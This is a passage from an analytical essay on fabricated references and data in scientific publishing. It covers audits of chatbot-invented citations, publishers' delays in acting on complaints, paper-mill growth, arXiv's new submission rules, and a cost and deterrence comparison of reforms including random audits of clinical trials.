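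When the two did not match, automatic filters removed formatting problems, and a language model set aside references that had only shortened or garbled a real title. The team searched four databases, including Google Scholar, for the rest. They counted a title as an error if it turned up under a different number and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere.

A program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing the program's verdicts. When the program called a reference fabricated, it was right 91% of the time, and a 9% error rate cannot explain a tenfold rise.

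The audit probably missed most of the invented references because it left out those without a PubMed number, and a chatbot can make up a title without attaching one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references, with or without such a number. Some references had no match even before chatbots existed, so the team counted only the increase since then. They estimated that by August 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were invented, roughly 20 times the rate Topaz and colleagues found at the end of that year. Their method cannot show which references are invented, and it would count anything else that made references harder to match after 2022.

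A smaller, hand-checked study also suggests an undercount. In *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026) found eight invented references among 127,063 in papers from 2023. That is about six times the *Lancet* rate for that year, although eight is a small number.

When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action, such as a correction or retraction, on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). This is weak evidence that editors ignore warnings, since probably nobody had warned most of them. Many of the papers were also only months old, and 91% had just one or two invented references, which may call for no more than a correction. A 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were invented is harder to excuse.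 CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the fakes fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as their authors.

Peer review does not seem to remove many invented references either. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 preprints with unmatched references from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, with their published journal versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Journals may have rejected other preprints with worse reference lists, which the comparison would not include. But the journals that accepted these papers mostly did not use a simple check that was available to them.

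### What happens after a complaint

*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) describes the outcome of complaints about 891 papers in 206 journals. The team sent the complaints between November 2017 and April 2024, explained each concern in detail, and wrote again if they heard nothing for six months.

By the end of April 2024, editors had decided on 263 of the papers (30%). They retracted 152, issued expressions of concern about 75, corrected six and found that 30 needed no action. Within a year, 13% of complaints had led to a decision. Allowing for the cases still open, the team estimated that it would take 38 months for half of the papers to get a decision. A British parliamentary committee recommended in 2023 that publishers assess such concerns and respond within two months.

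| Publisher | Papers flagged | Decided | Estimated median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 204 | 30% | 42 months |
| Taylor & Francis | 170 | 41% | 28 months |
| Springer | 154 | 33% | 25 months |
| Wiley Blackwell | 125 | 30% | 34 months |
| Wolters Kluwer | 45 | 49% | 18 months |
| Termedia | 11 | 0% | No decisions |
| Karger | 9 | 78% | 7 months |

In 86% of the decided cases, the editors retracted the paper or published an expression of concern, so most of the complaints they looked into were sound. The 628 open cases might be weaker, if editors settled the clearest ones first. Shivantha and colleagues doubt this. They list six simple cases that were still open, and think editors should need no more than two weeks to publish at least an expression of concern in such cases. They chose many papers by following authors they already suspected, and 674 of the 891 papers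 came from Egypt, so the 86% would not apply to complaints in general.

Some journals handle similar material much better than others. The *European Journal of Contraception and Reproductive Health Care* settled 19 of its 24 cases and retracted 18 papers. The journal *Contraception* settled none of its 11. Authors are unlikely to have sent all their unreliable papers to one of these journals and their good ones to the other, so the difference probably lies in how the journals handle complaints.

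Delay can affect patients. Guideline writers revised their advice on the foetal pillow, a device used in Caesarean sections, five years after the first concerns about the trial that dominated the evidence. There is little sign that journals are getting faster. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median time from publication to retraction of 21 months in 2000–2009 and 17 months in 2020–2023, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports a median of 2.2 years for papers on brain and spinal tumours. Both studies cover only retracted papers, so they leave out cases in which journals took no action.

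### Mill papers grow faster than retractions

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (*PNAS*, 2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues compared how fast paper-mill products and the measures against them were growing. They combined several specialists' lists of suspected mill papers, 32,786 in all. The yearly number of these papers doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all scientific papers every 15 years. If those trends continued, the number of new suspected mill papers per retraction would double about every 2.75 years.

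The doubling time of 1.5 years may be too short. Specialists have become much more interested in paper mills, and if people searched recent papers more thoroughly than old ones, the lists of suspected papers would grow faster than the mills' output. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Retractions also grow unevenly, because a single publisher's clean-up can dominate a year. According to Anikin, journals issued over 4,000 in 2022, over 10,000 in 2023 and about 5,000 in 2024.

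Journals have retracted 8,589 of the 29,956 suspect papers that the team could trace in a publication database, or 28.7%. This share depends less on how hard people look, because a specialist had already identified these papers. Poor detection therefore does not explain why the other 71% have not been retracted, though some of them may be genuine.

Databases such as Scopus can also stop listing a journal, which makes it less attractive to authors whose universities count only listed journals. Richardson and colleagues followed ARDA, a business that guaranteed publication in journals named on its website. Scopus later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus-listed journals that ARDA was advertising in 2020, or a third, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus journals. ARDA replaced the journals it lost, and its list grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus and its competitor Web of Science each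 drop about 100 journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers.

### What arXiv now requires

arXiv, the largest preprint server, relies on volunteer moderators to decide whether a submission is suitable to post. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, according to Avasthi (2026). The moderators already reject the worst papers more often. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Still, they estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past moderation.

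Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). arXiv complained that many of the reviews it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies", 404 Media reported. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested the reasoning behind the rule with two detectors of AI text. AI-written text was more common among reviews than among other papers, but reviews made up only about one in seven AI-written papers. The rule therefore does not cover most AI-written papers, and reviews seldom contain new results to fabricate, so it saves moderators work but does little against invented data.

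In January 2026 arXiv stopped letting new authors post with only a university email address. A first-time submitter now needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, Library Learning Space (2026) reports. This should hinder people who open new accounts to post fake papers, but it also makes posting harder for honest newcomers who don't know anyone in the field.

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the strictest rule, a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written. According to 404 Media, his examples included references to papers that do not exist and leftover chatbot comments, such as a note telling the author to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. After the ban, authors can submit only papers that have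 passed peer review elsewhere. A section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal (The Next Web, 2026).

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) how the ban works in practice. A detection program picks out suspect papers, and readers can report others. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added them without their knowledge. A banned author can ask to return after a year, and the demand for peer review typically ends after three papers that meet it. Sigurðsson said that new detection tools take a lot of work to test and install and soon go out of date, because AI changes and users adapt.

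Anna Abalkina, who traced conference papers to advertisements by paper mills, welcomed arXiv's ban as a measure against the mills. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who led the *PNAS* study, doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Staff have to judge each case and answer each appeal. If they pursue only a few cases, authors have little reason to change.

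A rough calculation supports Richardson. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 3,350 invented references appeared on arXiv in August 2025. At that rate, there would be about 40,000 a year. If affected papers averaged two each, moderators would have 20,000 papers a year to judge. At half an hour per paper, that is 10,000 hours of work, or more than five full-time jobs, not counting appeals.

The ban also catches carelessness more than fabrication. It catches an invented table if the author left the chatbot's note beside it, but without the note the table looks like any other. Dietterich argues that nothing in a paper can be trusted once its authors have shown that they did not check the AI's output. The evidence for this is mixed. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which half or more of the references had no match rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which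 up to a tenth had no match rose by 3.6 points. Most papers with unmatched references therefore seem to be otherwise ordinary, with one or two bad references. Nobody has tested whether their results are also less reliable. Rerunning the code of a few hundred such papers, and of similar papers with clean reference lists, would show whether invented references predict unreliable results.

In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at a time, with rejected papers counting towards the total. Avasthi objects that this ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare, although AI now lets honest researchers get results faster too. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose about 4% from September, to a record 42,152 in October. They might have risen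 further without the cap, but it restrains only people who submit a lot. A mill that sells papers to hundreds of customers, each with an account, would hardly be affected.

### Six reforms compared

| Reform | What it would catch | Main cost | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up every reference | Authors who did not check AI output | Very little | Few honest authors |
| Raw data at submission | Careless invented datasets | About three hours for each trial | Authors who may not share records |
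| Checks scaled to risk | Fakes in the studies that matter most | Less for each fake found | Authors in the selected fields |
| Flags that block acceptance | Fakes that screening finds but editors overlook | An examiner's time for each flag | Honest authors with a false flag |
| Faster corrections | No additional fakes, but known ones circulate for less time | Investigators and legal advice | Accused authors and journals |
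| Random audits | Any fake that an auditor can recognise | Several hours for each paper, more with a visit | All authors, by lottery |

Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers check references automatically before peer review. At the rate they found in early 2026, a publisher would flag about 36 of every 10,000 papers, and the authors could clear themselves in minutes by sending the papers they cited. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that existing tools vary in how well they work, so a person should still review each case. The check takes so little effort that journals should have to justify not using it.

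Demands for raw data have exposed many false clinical trials, and most authors comply when an editor asks at the right moment. However, *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, warns that AI trained on open repositories can produce datasets that meet the expected statistical standards without reflecting any experiment. This risk is a reason to keep checking shared data, but not much of a reason to share less. Large amounts of genuine data are already public, so withholding new files would hardly slow fabricators and would stop outsiders from examining those files.

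Scaling the checks to risk means spending the most time on papers that are more likely to be false or would do more harm. Clinical trials meet both criteria. Shivantha and colleagues cite a study of 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews, which are widely used summaries of medical evidence. The researchers judged 95 of the trials (25%) untrustworthy enough to exclude. Excluding them changed 14 of the reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions of six. If an examiner needs three hours for each paper, 1,000 hours cover about 333 papers, of which 83 would be untrustworthy at a rate of 25% but only seven at 2%. A journal should define risk by the type of study, because defining it by the author's country would repeat the unfairness of *Anaesthesia*'s early rule.

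Publishers could also choose which articles to audit by looking at who edited them. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors who had accepted unusually many papers that drew a retraction or public criticism, or whose own papers often went to such editors. These 45 handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it retracted, and 25 of them had written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. The journal later retracted about 212 of the roughly 3,600 articles they handled, or one in 17, compared with about one in 560 of the articles other editors handled. These figures overstate how well such an audit would work, because the researchers identified many of the editors from the retractions themselves. A rule applied in advance would do worse, though probably still better than chance.

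Many flags achieve nothing because nobody has to respond to them. The AI reviewers that Jiang and colleagues tested often flagged possible fabrication but still gave the paper a passing score. A journal could refuse to accept any flagged manuscript until a named person explains in writing why the flag was wrong. At an hour each, the 650 flags in the earlier worked example would take 650 hours, about a third of one person's working year. The rule would also delay 490 honest papers. Overworked staff might clear flags without checking them, so someone would need to recheck a random sample of the cleared flags.

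Journals could act faster if they did not have to establish guilt first. *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals* describes twelve meetings that editors and research integrity officers from three US institutions held on how to work together. They recommended, among other things, judging whether data are accurate separately from whether anyone meant to deceive. Richardson and colleagues go further by calling for separate bodies for detection, investigation and punishment, because journals and universities have conflicts of interest when they investigate their own papers and staff.

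Faster decisions would leave fewer unreliable papers in circulation without a notice. If people report 100 unreliable papers a year and each decision takes 38 months, about 317 reported papers are in circulation without a notice at any time. If each decision takes two months, there are about 17. But if journals issued notices before reaching a decision, they would mark some sound papers. In the women's health cases, 30 of the 263 decisions (11%) were that the paper needed no action, so an immediate expression of concern on every reported paper would have wrongly marked about one in nine. Such notices would do less damage if they stated only that an investigation was open and if journals removed them from papers that proved sound.

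### How often to audit

Screening and risk-based checks depend on signs that a careful fabricator can avoid. In a random audit, the journal chooses papers by lottery and examines the records behind them, so the audit doesn't depend on those signs. It can also discourage people from submitting fabricated papers.

Suppose an author gains 1 from publishing a fabricated paper and loses 10 if the journal exposes it. The journal audits a share *a* of papers, and an audit of a fake exposes it with probability *s*. The chance of exposure is then *as*, and the author's expected payoff is

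(1 − *as*) × 1 − *as* × 10 = 1 − 11*as*.

Fabrication stops being worthwhile when this falls below zero, which happens when *as* is more than 1/11. The journal therefore has to audit just over 9% of papers if audits always succeed, or just over 18% if they succeed half the time. For a loss of *L* in place of 10, the share audited must exceed 1/(*s*(1 + *L*)).

| Loss if exposed | Share to audit if audits always succeed | Share to audit if half succeed |
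|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | No share is enough |

The punishment matters as much as the audit. If a journal only rejects the paper, the author loses a few weeks and can try elsewhere, so even auditing every paper may not deter fabrication. If universities and editors rarely followed up, so that exposure led to a loss of 10 in only 30% of cases, the average loss would be 3 and the journal would have to audit at least a quarter of its papers. arXiv's one-year ban is a loss to someone who posts often, but not to a paper mill's customer who needs one publication.

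The calculation assumes that the author's alternative is to publish nothing. An author who can gain 0.8 by publishing the fake in a journal that does no audits will avoid the stricter journal once the chance of exposure there passes about 2%. A small audit programme could therefore quickly reduce the number of fakes in one journal without reducing the total. Large publishers, or the databases that determine which journals count, are better placed to require audits everywhere.

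A publisher with 10,000 submissions would need 2,700 hours to audit 9% of them at three hours each, and 5,400 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs, to audit 18%. It could save money by auditing only papers it is about to accept. If it accepts 30% of submissions, the figures fall to 810 and 1,620 hours. Hospital visits would cost far more, so the publisher might reserve them for a few of the audited trials.

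Mistakes do more harm when the penalty is severe. Suppose a publisher audits 1,800 submissions, 2% of which are fabricated, and the audits detect 18 of the 36 fakes. If the audits also wrongly condemn 1% of the 1,764 honest papers, the publisher will accuse about 18 honest authors, as many as the fabricators it catches. A suspicious audit result should therefore lead to an independent investigation, and the publisher should impose a penalty only if that investigation confirms the fabrication.

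People who use AI research agents may not know that their results are invented, so they are not weighing the gains from fraud, but they do decide how carefully to check. Suppose an agent's paper has a 20% chance of containing an invented result that the user could find and fix. If the chance of exposure is 1/11 and the loss from exposure is 10 times the value of the publication, leaving the paper unchecked lowers the user's expected payoff by a fifth of that value. Checking is worthwhile if the user values the effort it takes at less than that. A public audit policy would give honest but hurried authors a reason to read their agents' logs.

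### Making a fake worth less

Halving the value of a publication to its author would lower the required audit rate from 9% to just under 5%, as would doubling the penalty. Lower rewards would also reduce fabrication at journals that never audit, without anyone having to detect it.

Demand for papers can be very strong. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China in which 46.7% reported buying or selling papers, writing them for others, or having others write theirs. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* points out that public money supports this market through grants, institutional budgets and publication fees. Funders could therefore act without waiting for journals, for example by asking applicants for the records behind one of their papers.

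Lower rewards for publishing would matter most to people who publish because they must, and many researchers who cite invented references seem to be among them. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that last authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and that 32% had published none. Their output roughly doubled by 2025, which closed the gap. Penalties alone would fall heavily on newcomers, some of whom are badly trained rather than dishonest.

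Richardson and colleagues agree that competition for jobs and funding drives fraud, but they warn that many of the people who would have to change the system benefit from it. They therefore want better detection now. That seems right for journals, which can start auditing next year but cannot rewrite a hospital's promotion rules.

### A trial that journals could run

A journal could answer more of the open questions by testing random audits of clinical trials than by testing any other reform. All authors would agree at submission to a possible audit. In the first week, the journal would choose half of the trials by lottery and tell their authors to expect an examination of their patient records and possibly a visit. The other authors would receive the same notice only after peer review. The journal would then audit every trial in both groups that had not been withdrawn or rejected, so it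 would not knowingly publish a fake for the sake of the experiment.

If early withdrawals were more common in the group with early notice, and a smaller share of the remaining trials were fabricated, that would mean audits deter fabricators. If withdrawals rose but the fabricated share stayed the same, the audits would be driving away honest authors just as often as fabricators. If neither changed, fabricators would seem to ignore the risk or expect to pass.

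The journal would also run its usual screening on every manuscript and hide the results from the auditors and editors. Comparing these results with the audits would show what share of fabricated trials the screening catches and how many honest trials it flags, with fabricated trials as common as they are in real submissions. Auditors would record the hours that they and the authors spent on the audits.

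John Carlisle judged 17% of trials fatally flawed in the second period of his audit at *Anaesthesia*. To be reasonably sure of detecting a fall from 17% to 10%, the experiment would need about 375 audited trials in each group. Auditing all 750 at three hours each would take 2,250 hours, a little over a year of full-time work for one person. *Anaesthesia* assessed 212 trials in a year, so four journals of that size could finish in about a year if few trials dropped out before the audit. The journals should also trace every withdrawn manuscript for two years to see how many of the suspicious ones were published elsewhere.
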